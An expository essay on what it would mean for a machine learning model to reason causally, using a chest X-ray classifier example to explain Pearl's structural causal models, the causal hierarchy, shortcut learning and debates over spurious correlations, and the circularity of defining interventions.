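# What it would mean for a machine learning model to reason causally, and how the claim can be tested

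## Correlations, interventions and counterfactuals

Causal reasoning is reasoning about what produces what, including what would happen if somebody changed something and what would have happened if it had been different. People often claim that a machine learning model can or can't do this, but they seldom name the evidence that would settle the matter. The question here is what such a claim could mean and how to test it.

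The running example is the chest X-ray classifier. A *classifier* is a program that takes an input, here an image, and returns a category or a probability for each category. The *label* is the answer people have given for an example ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia"). The *training distribution* is the population the examples came from, including its mix of patients, machines and hospital practices. Training adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, so a good classifier approximates the conditional probability P(pneumonia | image), which is the share of patients with pneumonia among the cases in that population that look like this one.

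A correlation does not show which way the causation runs. Pneumonia causes a shadow on a chest X-ray, and painting a shadow on the film does not cause pneumonia, but the correlation between the two is the same in both directions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who built much of the modern theory around this gap, pointed out in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) that the notation of probability cannot express the fact that symptoms do not cause diseases. An algebraic equation does not fix the direction either, because anyone can rearrange "shadow = β × severity + other factors" to put severity on the left, as though the shadow produced the illness.

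### Structural causal models

Pearl's remedy is to replace equations with one-way rules. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) writes a *structural causal model* as ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. U is a set of noise variables, which stand for everything outside the model, and P(U) is their probability distribution. V is the set of variables the model is about. For each variable in V, F contains a rule that computes that variable's value from its direct causes and some of the noise. If the rules contain no loops, one draw of the noise fixes every variable in V, and many draws generate a population.

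A *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An arrow allows for an influence of any strength, so the graph's main assumptions are its missing arrows, each of which means that one variable has no direct effect on another. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the rule for X with the constant x and leaves every other rule unchanged. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the cases in which X happened to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y across the whole population in the changed model, where X equals x for everyone. These two distributions can differ a lot.

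### The portable scanner

Take an invented hospital with 1,000 patients and one film for each. In intensive care there are 200 patients, half of whom have pneumonia. The other 800 are outpatients, and 5% of them have it. Staff use a portable scanner for 90% of the intensive-care patients, who are hard to move, and for 10% of the outpatients. Everybody else goes to a fixed machine. As a structural causal model, with three independent noise terms spread evenly between 0 and 1:

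- The ward W is intensive care if U_W < 0.2, and outpatient otherwise.
- The scanner S is portable if U_S < 0.9 (intensive care) or U_S < 0.1 (outpatients), and fixed otherwise.
- The disease D is present if U_D < 0.5 (intensive care) or U_D < 0.05 (outpatients), and absent otherwise.

The graph is S ← W → D. The ward is a confounder, and no arrow joins the scanner to the disease. The expected counts are:

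| Ward | Scanner | Films | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Portable | 180 | 90 |
| Intensive care | Fixed | 20 | 10 |
| Outpatient | Portable | 80 | 4 |
| Outpatient | Fixed | 720 | 36 |

So pneumonia is present in 94 of the 260 portable films (36%) and in 46 of the 740 others (6%). A classifier that can spot a portable film will predict better by using that fact, and for this hospital's patients the higher estimate is correct. (Researchers have caught real classifiers using cues of this sort.)

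The intervention do(S = portable) replaces the scanner rule with a constant and leaves the rules for ward and disease unchanged. Because the disease rule doesn't include the scanner, 100 intensive-care patients and 40 outpatients still have pneumonia, which is 14% of all patients. The figure is also 14% under do(S = fixed). If the hospital switched everyone to portable machines and the order changed nothing else (a real order might well), a classifier that had learned to predict a 36% chance of pneumonia for portable films would overestimate the rate by a factor of about two and a half.

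That calculation read the answer off the rules. In practice nobody has the rules, only the records, and *back-door adjustment* is a way to get from the records to the same number. Compare two formulas, where w ranges over the two wards:

P(D | S = s) = Σ_w P(D | s, w) · P(w | s)

P(D | do(S = s)) = Σ_w P(D | s, w) · P(w)

Only the weights differ. Intensive-care patients supply 180 of the 260 portable films, or 69%, and the first formula gives their 50% pneumonia rate that much weight: 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.05 ≈ 0.36. The second formula weights the wards by their share of all patients, which is 20% and 80%:

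P(D | do(portable)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.14

For fixed machines the sum is the same, because the pneumonia rate within each ward is the same on either scanner.

The graph justifies the second formula. A *back-door path* from S to D is a route between them that begins with an arrow pointing into S, here S ← W → D. A set of variables satisfies Pearl's criterion if it blocks every such path and contains nothing that S affects. Here the ward alone is enough.

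Adjusting for every recorded variable can introduce errors, because adjusting for a common *effect* of two variables can create a correlation between them. For example, two fair coin tosses are independent, but once someone reports that at least one came up tails, learning that the first is heads makes the second certain to be tails. Pearl accordingly warned against the habit of conditioning on as many prior measurements as possible. A statistical test cannot identify the right set of variables to adjust for either. If this hospital had not recorded the ward, the 36% and the 6% would fit the world described above and a world in which portable scanners give people pneumonia equally well, and a million more films would not show which was true.

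### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) presents for a machine learning audience. For the hospital they look like this:

1. **Association** (seeing). Given that a film came from a portable scanner, how likely is pneumonia? 36%.
2. **Intervention** (doing). If the hospital used portable scanners for everyone, what share of patients would have pneumonia? 14%.
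3. **Counterfactual** (imagining). This intensive-care patient had a portable film and has pneumonia. Would she have had it if staff had used the fixed machine?

The third question is about one patient and a scan that didn't happen. A structural causal model answers it by keeping her noise the same and changing a rule. She has pneumonia, so her U_D was below 0.5. If we set her scanner to fixed, leave U_D unchanged and run the rules again, she still has pneumonia, so the answer is yes, with certainty.

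The three levels give different results in an example from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020). A drug helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors give it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, who in this population are all resistant. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated patients, so the drug looks excellent, but only because doctors mostly chose patients it helps. If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would. At the third level, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 90% of the untreated patients who lived would have died with it.

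Statisticians often express these ideas in Donald Rubin's *potential-outcomes* notation, which *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) popularized. Each unit u has an outcome under treatment, Y_t(u), and one under control, Y_c(u), and the causal effect is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference, so experiments estimate the average difference over a population. Solving the altered rules in Pearl's models gives the same quantities.

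### The causal hierarchy theorem

A structural causal model can be used to answer questions at all three levels, and the answers at the third level determine those at the other two. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, in general, lower-level data are not enough to answer higher-level questions. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost every structural causal model, there is another that matches it on all the facts at a lower level but differs at a higher level.

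In the hospital example, suppose instead that the ward doesn't influence pneumonia but pneumonia sends people to intensive care, so that the graph is D → W → S. Let 14% of patients have pneumonia, and let 71% of those and 12% of the rest be in intensive care. Every cell in the table of 1,000 films stays the same, up to rounding. The two models also agree that changing scanners does nothing. But if the hospital moved every patient into intensive care, half of them would have pneumonia under the original model, and 14% would, as before, under the reversed one. No amount of observational data on these three variables favours one answer over the other.

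The step from the second level to the third also fails, because models that predict the same trial results can give different counterfactual answers. Suppose we change only the disease rule for intensive care in the original model: a patient scanned on a portable scanner has pneumonia if U_D < 0.5, and one scanned on a fixed machine has it if U_D ≥ 0.5. A randomised trial of scanners would find 50% pneumonia in both arms, just as it would under the old rule. But the patient in the third question, who certainly would have had pneumonia anyway under the old rule, certainly would *not* have had it under the new one. (Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point with a treatment and a patient who died.) Any doctor would reject the new rule as absurd for scanners, but only by using knowledge of scanners that the trial didn't supply. The same kind of rule would be plausible for a drug that cures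 some patients and harms as many others.

"Almost every" has a technical meaning. Suppose a model is drawn at random from all the models over a fixed list of observed variables, using any smooth probability distribution. The chance that a higher level collapses into a lower one in that model is zero, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero chance of being exactly one half. Exceptions exist for the step from intervention to counterfactuals, but not for the step from observation to intervention. For example, if X is a fair coin flip and Y copies X, experiments determine every counterfactual.

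The theorem seems to be a poor guide to how *often* real systems are exceptional, because nature doesn't draw its mechanisms from a smooth distribution. Light switches, for example, copy their input rather reliably, and they are not rare. But an exception is useful only to someone who knows they are facing one. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, addressed this with a second meaning of "almost all". They showed that the models in which counterfactuals follow from experiments form a *meager* set, a topological notion of smallness that involves no random draw. They also showed that statistical data could never verify that the true model belongs to this set. Knowing the order in time of all the variables doesn't change this.

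### Assumptions that make an answer possible

None of this makes causal inference hopeless. A quantity is *identifiable* if any two models that satisfy the stated assumptions and agree on the data must also agree on that quantity, and a good deal of the field consists of finding assumptions that achieve this. For the step from observation to intervention, the main ones are these:

- **A known graph with no unobserved confounders.** Every interventional probability then follows from observational data. The back-door calculation above is a case of this.
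- **A known graph with some unobserved confounders.** Sometimes an answer follows and sometimes not. Bareinboim and colleagues exhibit two models with the same graph and the same observational data in which P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 5/8 and 1/4.
- **Faithfulness.** This is the assumption that when two variables are independent in the data, the graph's structure is the reason, and two influences haven't cancelled out by luck. It often allows researchers to recover part of an unknown graph. It would not separate the two hospitals above, which have the same pattern of independence.
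- **Linear rules with non-Gaussian noise** (that is, noise that doesn't follow a bell curve), again without unobserved confounders. Ibeling and Icard cite the result that observational data then suffice to learn the whole model.

The data can sometimes refute such assumptions but can't prove them. For example, the scanner graph implies that within each ward pneumonia is equally common on both machines, which the table could have contradicted. A randomised trial needs fewer assumptions because it physically replaces the rule for X with a coin toss, which no confounder can influence.

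Even a trial is usually not enough to answer questions at the third level, and *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) calls most counterfactual statements impossible to verify empirically. An extra assumption can still make some of these questions answerable. One common choice is *monotonicity*, or "no harm", which *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats as the assumption that some joint probability no trial can measure is zero. For instance, if we assume that a portable scanner never *prevents* pneumonia, then it can't cause any either, because pneumonia rates are equal in the two arms of the scanner trial. This answers the question about the patient.

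The boundary between interventions and counterfactuals is also less firm than it used to look. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) challenge the common belief that no experiment can sample from a counterfactual distribution. Park and Lee build on that work for systems where an experimenter can feed different versions of an input to different mechanisms in the same unit. Whether that is possible depends on the system, and a counterfactual can be well defined even if no experiment can sample from it.

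Bareinboim and colleagues' table of the three levels places supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and so the X-ray classifier, under association. A trained model may still be able to answer a causal question, because the theorem concerns what follows from data *without further assumptions*, and a model might get its assumptions from its designers, from experimental data, or from text in which people describe what causes what. But if a classifier trained only on films and labels gives the right answer about do(portable), something other than the correlations in those films, possibly luck, must account for it.

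## Five different claims that one phrase covers

People who say that a model reasons causally may have a question like the one about do(portable) in mind, but often they mean something else. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) gets the credit for passing a quiz about interventions. An X-ray classifier gets it for using the lungs and ignoring the corner of the film, and a laboratory agent for finding out which valve is faulty. Evidence for one of these abilities can be no evidence at all for another. At least five claims are in circulation:

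| Claim | What it predicts | What would refute it | Cheaper explanation to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** The model answers causal questions correctly | Right answers to new questions, including when the numbers or the causal graph change | Wrong answers once a change to the graph changes the right answer | Recall of published answers, or a pattern in the wording |
| **B.** It finds out causes from data or experiments | It identifies the cause in a system it has never met | It does no better than picking the strongest correlation | Recall of how such systems usually work |
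| **C.** Its predictions rest on causes and not on shortcuts | Its output follows the named causes and ignores the shortcut | The output moves when only the shortcut changes | Cause and shortcut go together in the test set, so either would earn the score |
| **D.** Its internals hold a causal model that produces its answers | Altering the part that stands for a variable changes the answers as the causal model implies | Altering that part does nothing, or the wrong thing | The information is in there, but the answers come from somewhere else |
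| **E.** It keeps working when the world changes | Accuracy holds after a stated change | Accuracy falls after that change | An easy test set, in which the change left the shortcut intact |

The simpler explanations are often good ones. CLadder is a widely used program that generates quiz questions about causation. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on surface features of CLadder's questions got 87% right, roughly what current language models achieve.

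Claim C is meaningless without a target, because a feature can only be a cause *of* something. If the target is pneumonia itself, no shadow on the film is a cause, because the disease produces the shadow. Predicting the disease from the film is *anticausal prediction*, which means predicting a cause from its effects. If the target is the label, and a radiologist wrote the label after looking at the film, then the shadow is one of the label's causes. Researchers haven't settled on the direction of causation between categories and data. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) cites some papers in which categories cause the data, some in which the data cause the categories, and some with a mixture.

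### How the claims come apart

A system can give right answers without an internal causal model. For example, a lookup table that lists the three hospital questions from the previous section with their answers (36%, 14%, yes) would get them all right, but it contains no rule connecting wards, scanners and disease. If intensive care has 300 of the 1,000 patients instead of 200, the right answer to the second question becomes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 18.5%, but the table still gives 14%. A longer table could cover that case too, so right answers alone never prove that a system contains a causal model. However, a lookup table becomes a less plausible explanation as the questions get more varied, because it has to grow with every new combination.

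A program could also contain a working causal model that is wrong, such as the reversed hospital from the previous section. Its answers would come from a causal model by any standard, but they would be wrong about what happens when the original hospital moves every patient to intensive care.

Suppose a classifier relies on spotting portable scanners, and a group of hospitals all use those scanners mainly in intensive care. In the first hospital, 36% of portable films and 6% of the others come from patients with pneumonia. In a second hospital, which uses the scanners the same way and has 300 intensive-care patients, the figures are 41% and 7%. The classifier works almost as well there, so it satisfies E for this group of hospitals, but it fails C because it doesn't use the lungs at all.

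The same problem arises with Coloured MNIST, a standard test made of handwritten digits whose colour is a clue to the label. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), ordinary methods stay accurate on versions where colour and label are related in the usual way, but do badly where the relationship is reversed. Whether they count as robust therefore depends on which version is used for the test. The opposite can also happen, when a classifier uses only the lungs but still fails in a hospital whose machines blur the faint shadows it needs.

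A model can be good at answering causal questions and still be poor at finding causes. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, had models investigate simulated systems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 96% of the questions it was given, such as whether one variable affects another. But when it had to work out on its own which of about 25 controls would repair a failing system, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of cases. The given questions also required some data-gathering, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the two abilities. Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowing how greenhouses or bioreactors usually work didn't help.

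Even claim A can be divided further. In *CCRV-Bench* (2026), models that take both images and text were better at recognising a causal structure than at predicting what an intervention would do.

Learning which actions work doesn't require an internal causal model either. Lange and Kording give the example of model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward, without building an explicit model of its surroundings.

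### What the phrase leaves out

The sentence "this classifier reasons causally about pneumonia" doesn't specify which variables are involved, what change somebody might make, what that change should affect, or which rival explanation the evidence rules out. This makes the claim very easy to support. Someone could cite a high score on new X-rays, since a model that understood the disease would presumably get one, or a heat map with a bright patch over the lungs, or a fluent explanation. A bad result is just as easy to dismiss, because there is always another sense in which the model might be reasoning causally.

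A testable claim is that, if the hospital scans everyone on a portable machine and nothing else changes, the classifier's average estimate will stay near 14%. If the classifier has learned the scanner cue, its average estimate will be far above 14%, which will clearly refute the claim.

Sceptics leave the same gaps. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) says that to reason causally "is to inhabit a horizon in which possibilities unfold", and it's hard to imagine a score that would show whether a program does this. The paper's examples are much easier to check. One is that a model equivocates when asked whether a glass would have shattered if a woman hadn't dropped it. But this is a prediction about right answers, and a model that answered well would not count against the thesis about horizons.

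A claim that a model reasons causally should also specify the environment. Lange and Kording argue that human causal thinking suits the *human niche*, the surroundings, limits and goals that people have. People explain a broken vase by the cat that knocked it off the shelf, although an explanation in terms of stress and crack propagation would be more physically accurate. They also apply what they know about cups to bowls, an analogy that structural causal models express awkwardly at best. On this view, causality is "operational, contextual, and subjective", and a causal model is good if it helps a limited agent to act.

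If they are right, a system could reason very well about causes in a kitchen and poorly in a radiology department, and there may be no answer to whether it reasons causally *in general*. Even so, once someone has named the setting and the goal, an agent can be plainly wrong about what a switch does.

### What makes a pattern "spurious"

Researchers who doubt that a model reasons causally often object that it relies on *spurious* patterns, but "spurious" is no clearer than "reasons causally". Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complained in the Weights & Biases interview *Zack Chase Lipton — The Medical Machine Learning Landscape* that authors call a model biased or dependent on spurious patterns without any clear technical sense of what they mean. Suppose a classifier recognises seagulls by the beach behind them. This seems wrong, but standard learning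 theory can't explain why, because its only criterion is whether a feature predicts the label, and the beach does.

Lipton proposes reading semantics causally, as what makes the label apply. For example, a seagull in a car park is still a seagull, and a loan applicant who borrows smarter shoes is no more likely to repay. The published version, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), suggests that a factor is spuriously correlated with a label if intervening on the factor would not affect whether the label applies, "or vice versa".

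They tested the idea on film reviews. Paid workers rewrote each review to reverse its verdict, making only the necessary changes, so a positive review of a horror film became a negative review of the same horror film. One neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, which is not much better than guessing. After training on both sets together, which doubled the number of examples, it classified 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the rewritten reviews correctly. In the original reviews, the word "horror" had counted against a film and "romance" in its favour, but these effects largely cancelled out in the combined set.

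Reviews suit this treatment because their words determine the verdict. X-rays are harder, because editing the shadow out of a film doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia. If that is what the label means, the shadow doesn't cause the label. The words "or vice versa" cover the shadow, because giving the patient pneumonia would produce it. But they also cover the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (*pneumothorax*). The collapse leads to the drain, so the link is causal, yet *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) gives the drain as a typical shortcut. The shortcut is unwanted because a classifier that detects drains finds patients whose doctors already know about the collapsed lung.

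Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, later conceded that the causal model behind the rewriting method remained unclear and offered a simplified one. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) instead calls a feature spurious if its relationship with the label varies once the model is in use. By that definition, the drain is spurious if the classifier moves to a clinic that takes its X-rays before treatment, but not if the classifier stays where it is and nothing changes there.

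Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, analysed 65 works to see what researchers had in mind. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal and arises by chance or from a common cause. In machine learning they found four other grounds for complaint:

- The pattern is irrelevant to the task.
- It doesn't generalise to new data.
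- A human wouldn't use it.
- Using it does harm.

Their example is a pneumonia classifier from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues. It had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. All four complaints fit this case, which is perhaps why it's easy to avoid choosing between them.

In other cases the complaints conflict. High tides and bright nights go together because the phase of the moon governs both. The correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it's stable, and anyone could use it to predict the tide. Online mentions of minority groups do correlate with abuse, but a filter that relies on this correlation will remove harmless posts. Human-likeness is an odd standard for a system that is supposed to outperform doctors. Bell and Wang also found that authors who appeal to generalisation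 rarely specify which new data they mean. They can't mean all possible data, because every correlation fails in some conceivable population.

The vagueness causes practical problems. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark do poorly on another. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" (after the horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's cues) and "confounders" as terms for one phenomenon. In causal theory, though, a confounder is a common cause, so a token in the corner of an X-ray, which doesn't cause pneumonia, isn't one.

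### "Causal" in two medical imaging papers

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chest X-ray Image Classification*, wanted to stop things like medical devices and letters printed on the film from misleading a classifier. In their causal graph, the image D produces a "causal feature" X and a "confounding feature" C, and both influence the classifier's prediction Y. Because X ← D → C → Y is a back-door path, they aim for P(Y | do(X)) and use the adjustment formula, Σ_c P(Y | X, c) · P(c).

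A network splits the features of each film into two parts. Training pushes the first part to predict the diseases and the second to favour no disease over any other. The method then adds the second part of one film to the first part of another and trains the classifier to predict the label of the film that supplied the first part. Averaging over these borrowed second parts stands in for the sum over c, with every c treated as equally likely.

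This is a reasonable way to make predictions less sensitive to the features in the second part, but the names are misleading. Nothing in the training identifies which features are signs of disease. The first part gets whatever predicts the label, so a chest drain that reliably accompanies a collapsed lung would presumably end up among the "causal" features. The graph doesn't include the disease either. An intervention on X changes a step in the program's calculation, and it would still affect the output if X were the drain.

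Nie and colleagues tested the method on the official split of ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays covering 14 diseases. They measured the *AUC*, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The method's average AUC was 0.857, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.849 to 0.864. The best earlier method had 0.850, which lies inside that interval. Without the causal module, the average fell to 0.824, so the module seems to help with prediction.

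But a shortcut that works in the training films will usually work in test films from the same collection, so we can't tell from the score whether the predictions rest on signs of disease (C). E could not be tested either, because the setting did not change. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blanked out the lungs in another collection, and classifiers trained and tested on what remained still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia.

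The paper also shows heat maps for four kinds of difficult film, which Nie and colleagues say "prove" that the method dealt with the problems. The maps are only weak evidence of what the classifier uses. A model can remain biased even when its map looks reasonable, as Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*. They also cite Nie and colleagues' method as one that uses back-door adjustment to reduce confounding, so the causal description has been repeated without a test to support it.

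The other paper, *When Models Learn to Ask Why* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), presents MedCausalX, a model that writes answers to questions about medical images. It is built to locate the anatomy first, then describe the abnormality, then give the diagnosis. For training, Lin and colleagues paired correct lines of reasoning with flawed ones, made for instance by shifting the box that marks an organ or swapping the name of an abnormality. The model learns to write a first analysis and then check it. Further training rewards right answers, the right format, and steps that another model, GPT-4o, judges to be causally consistent. Lin and colleagues describe the altered samples as proxies for interventions, not exact interventions.

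MedCausalX averaged 81.2% accuracy on four sets of medical questions, against 79.1% for the best rival, and its rate of hallucinated findings was 36.4%, against 47.1%. The boxes it drew also overlapped better with the correct ones. In the supplement, however, Lin and colleagues average accuracy with box overlap and take the top score to demonstrate "superior causal reasoning capabilities".

Neither ingredient measures that, because a model could name a disease and draw a box in the right place purely by association. In one of the supplement's showcase examples of causal reasoning, the model has to say how many lungs a chest X-ray shows. It writes two long paragraphs and answers "2", but it would give the same answer if it had only learned that people generally have two.

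Questions like this one aren't causal, so accuracy on them is little evidence for A. Box overlap has some bearing on C, since a model that can find the right region is at least able to use it, but the diagnosis may not depend on the box. GPT-4o's verdict covers only the written steps, which can be coherent without having produced the answer, so D is open too. Neither paper tests B or was designed to.

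MedCausalX has its best evidence on E. On three sets of questions from outside its main benchmarks, it scored 57.4%, compared with 49.2% for the next best model. That is a sizeable lead, and Nie and colleagues have nothing comparable. But the images, questions and specialities all changed at once, and the training dataset already included some endoscopy and skin images, two of the kinds tested. The lead could also come from the extra annotation, whether or not that annotation is causal. Lin and colleagues did remove components to see what each contributed. Without the reward for causal consistency, for example, average accuracy on the four main sets of questions fell from 81.2% to 73.0%. But they report these comparisons on the main benchmarks, which doesn't show what produced the lead on the outside questions.

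## Why a causal model can fail to make a testable prediction

The claim about the portable scanners assumed that the hospital scans everyone on a portable machine *and nothing else changes*. Suppose the hospital gives the order, and afterwards 18% of its patients have pneumonia instead of the 14% that the causal model predicted. A defender of the model can reply that the order must have changed something else, perhaps by attracting sicker patients. That may be true, but if the only evidence for it is that the figure wasn't 14%, no result could count against the model.

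*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) formalizes this worry as a theorem. An intervention is defined within a model, while an *action* is something people do in the world, such as sending a memo to the radiology department. A causal model predicts the results of interventions, so it makes no prediction about the memo until researchers decide which intervention, if any, sending it corresponds to, and they often skip that step.

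### Omar and Sofia

The paper opens with a conversation. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which are jointly normal with mean 0, variances 1 and 2, and covariance 1. He is sure that there is no confounder, but he doesn't know which one causes the other. Two models fit his data perfectly:

- **A → B.** A has mean 0 and variance 1, and B equals A plus independent noise with variance 1.
- **B → A.** B has mean 0 and variance 2, and A equals half of B plus independent noise with variance 0.5.

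The two models make different predictions for do(B = 5). If A causes B, the rule for A doesn't include B, so A keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1. If B causes A, then A has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. An experiment that sets B to 5 should show which model is right.

Sofia is certain that A causes B, and she tells Omar to set B to 5. After his first attempt, A has mean 2 and variance 4, and B has mean 0 and variance 7. Sofia correctly points out that B isn't 5. After his second attempt, B is always 5, but A is always 1. Sofia objects that he has also intervened on A, and tells him to leave A's distribution alone. After his third attempt, B is always 5 and A has mean 0 and variance 1, so Sofia concludes that she was right.

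Suppose a colleague believes that B causes A. In her model, A should have had mean 2.5, so she would reject the result that pleased Sofia and conclude that Omar had tampered with A. She would keep sending him back until A had mean 2.5 and variance 0.5, and then claim that she was right. Both women are applying the textbook definition, on which an intervention on B leaves the rule for A unchanged. But they have different rules for A, and each uses her own to check whether Omar did as she asked.

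Sofia's prediction could mean two things. The first is that *anything* Omar does to make B equal 5 will leave A with mean 0 and variance 1. This is testable, but it's false even if A causes B, because Omar found a way to make B equal 5 and A equal 1. The second is that anything that makes B equal 5 *without changing the distribution of A* will leave A with mean 0 and variance 1. This is true whichever way the causation runs, so it isn't a testable prediction.

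### The impossibility result

Jørgensen and colleagues describe the world as a list of actions and the distribution each one produces, without assuming that the world is itself a causal model. Their causal models are *causal Bayesian networks*, which give each variable a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes, instead of the rule with noise used in a structural causal model. (They think the argument applies equally to structural models.) An *interpretation* is a policy for deciding which interventions, if any, an action counts as. A model is *interventionally valid* under an interpretation if every action that counts as an intervention produces the distribution the model predicts for that intervention.

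Sofia counts an action as an intervention if it makes the targeted variables behave as intended, leaves all the others behaving as the model describes, and creates no dependence that the graph excludes. An action meets these conditions exactly when its result matches the model's prediction. Under this policy, every model that fits the observational data is interventionally valid, which is why Jørgensen and colleagues call it the circular interpretation.

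Perhaps Sofia simply chose a bad policy. Here are four things that one might reasonably want from a better one:

- **D1.** If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model gives for some intervention, the action counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action never counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller has on the list.
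- **D4.** An action that creates dependencies the graph excludes doesn't count as an intervention at all.

By the theorem, any policy with all four properties is the circular one, at least for actions that change the data.

Omar's attempt that gave A = 1 and B = 5 shows how the proof works. Suppose a critic wants to count it as do(B = 5), so that the failed prediction is evidence against Sofia's model. Her model also allows the intervention do(A = 1, B = 5), whose predicted result is what Omar saw, so by D1 the action counts as that intervention too. By D3, adding it to the list can't cancel the critic's original classification. D2 then requires the model to predict the same result for both interventions. It doesn't, because A varies under do(B = 5) but is always 1 under do(A = 1, B = 5). So the critic has to withdraw the classification, and the prediction about do(B = 5) remains untested.

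A defender can always rescue the model in this way. If the result of an action fits the graph, as D4 requires, the defender can use the new data to find how each variable now depends on its direct causes, and replace the model's old rules with the new ones. This replacement is an intervention, perhaps on every variable at once, that predicts the result perfectly. By the same steps as before, the action can then count as a different intervention only if that intervention predicts the same result.

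The proof takes only a few lines, and philosophers had suspected a circularity here for years. But it qualifies the common belief that a model that fits the observational data can still fail in a randomised experiment. The model can fail only after somebody has settled which intervention the experiment carries out.

### Ways out of the circle

To escape, one has to give up at least one of the four properties. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a policy for each.

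Without D1, we can require *perfect* interventions, which cut a variable off from all its causes. A variable that still depends on its causes then counts as not intervened on, and the model fails if it gets that dependence wrong.

Without D2, an action can count as an intervention on each variable whose behaviour it changed, whatever else it did. Omar's action, which set A = 1 and B = 5, would count as do(A = 1), as do(B = 5) and as both together, and a valid model would have to make correct predictions for all three.

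If we apply these definitions to Omar's three results, they disagree about nearly everything:

| Result of Omar's action | Circular policy | Only perfect interventions count | Every changed variable counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B shift but stay correlated | Refutes neither model | Refutes both | Refutes both |
| A is always 1, B is always 5 | Refutes neither | Refutes neither | Refutes both |
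| A is unchanged, B is always 5 | Refutes neither | Refutes neither | Refutes B → A |

Under the perfect-intervention policy, the attempt that Sofia dismissed is evidence against her model. B was still correlated with A, so the action counts as resetting A to mean 2 and variance 4. Her model then predicts a mean of 2 for B, but Omar observed 0. The result she was pleased with doesn't refute her colleague, who can describe it as a perfect intervention on both variables.

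Under either policy, a test can refute a model that correctly describes the system. If only perfect interventions count, this can happen when an action cuts one variable off from its causes and merely adjusts another. If every changed variable counts, it can happen when an action affects two variables at once, and such actions are hard to rule out in practice. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a two-variable system with four actions, each affecting both variables, in which the correct model fails and a model with the arrow reversed passes every test.

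The policy closest to common sense gives up both D1 and D2. Under this policy, an action counts as an intervention only if it's the *simplest* way of carrying that intervention out. Suppose a study is meant to find out what smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week does to the heart, but the participants also take up rigorous exercise. The study won't answer the question, because smoking the pack without taking up exercise would be simpler.

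But this policy requires a measure of simplicity, and whether the model is valid can depend on the measure. Suppose there are six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left-hand positions win and one loses, so a model in which the side causes the reward predicts that going left wins two times in three. If the simplest way to go left is the least specific one, which is to choose at random among the three positions, the model is valid. If the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps, going left always leads to the losing position, and the model is wrong. Taking the measure from the causal model itself would bring back the circularity.

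The remaining options, dropping D3 or dropping D4, look worse. Without D3, the classification of an action depends on what else is on the modeller's list, and Jørgensen and colleagues don't expect their policy of this kind to be useful. Without D4, only models with missing arrows can fail, so neither of Omar's two models could fail, because each has an arrow between its only two variables.

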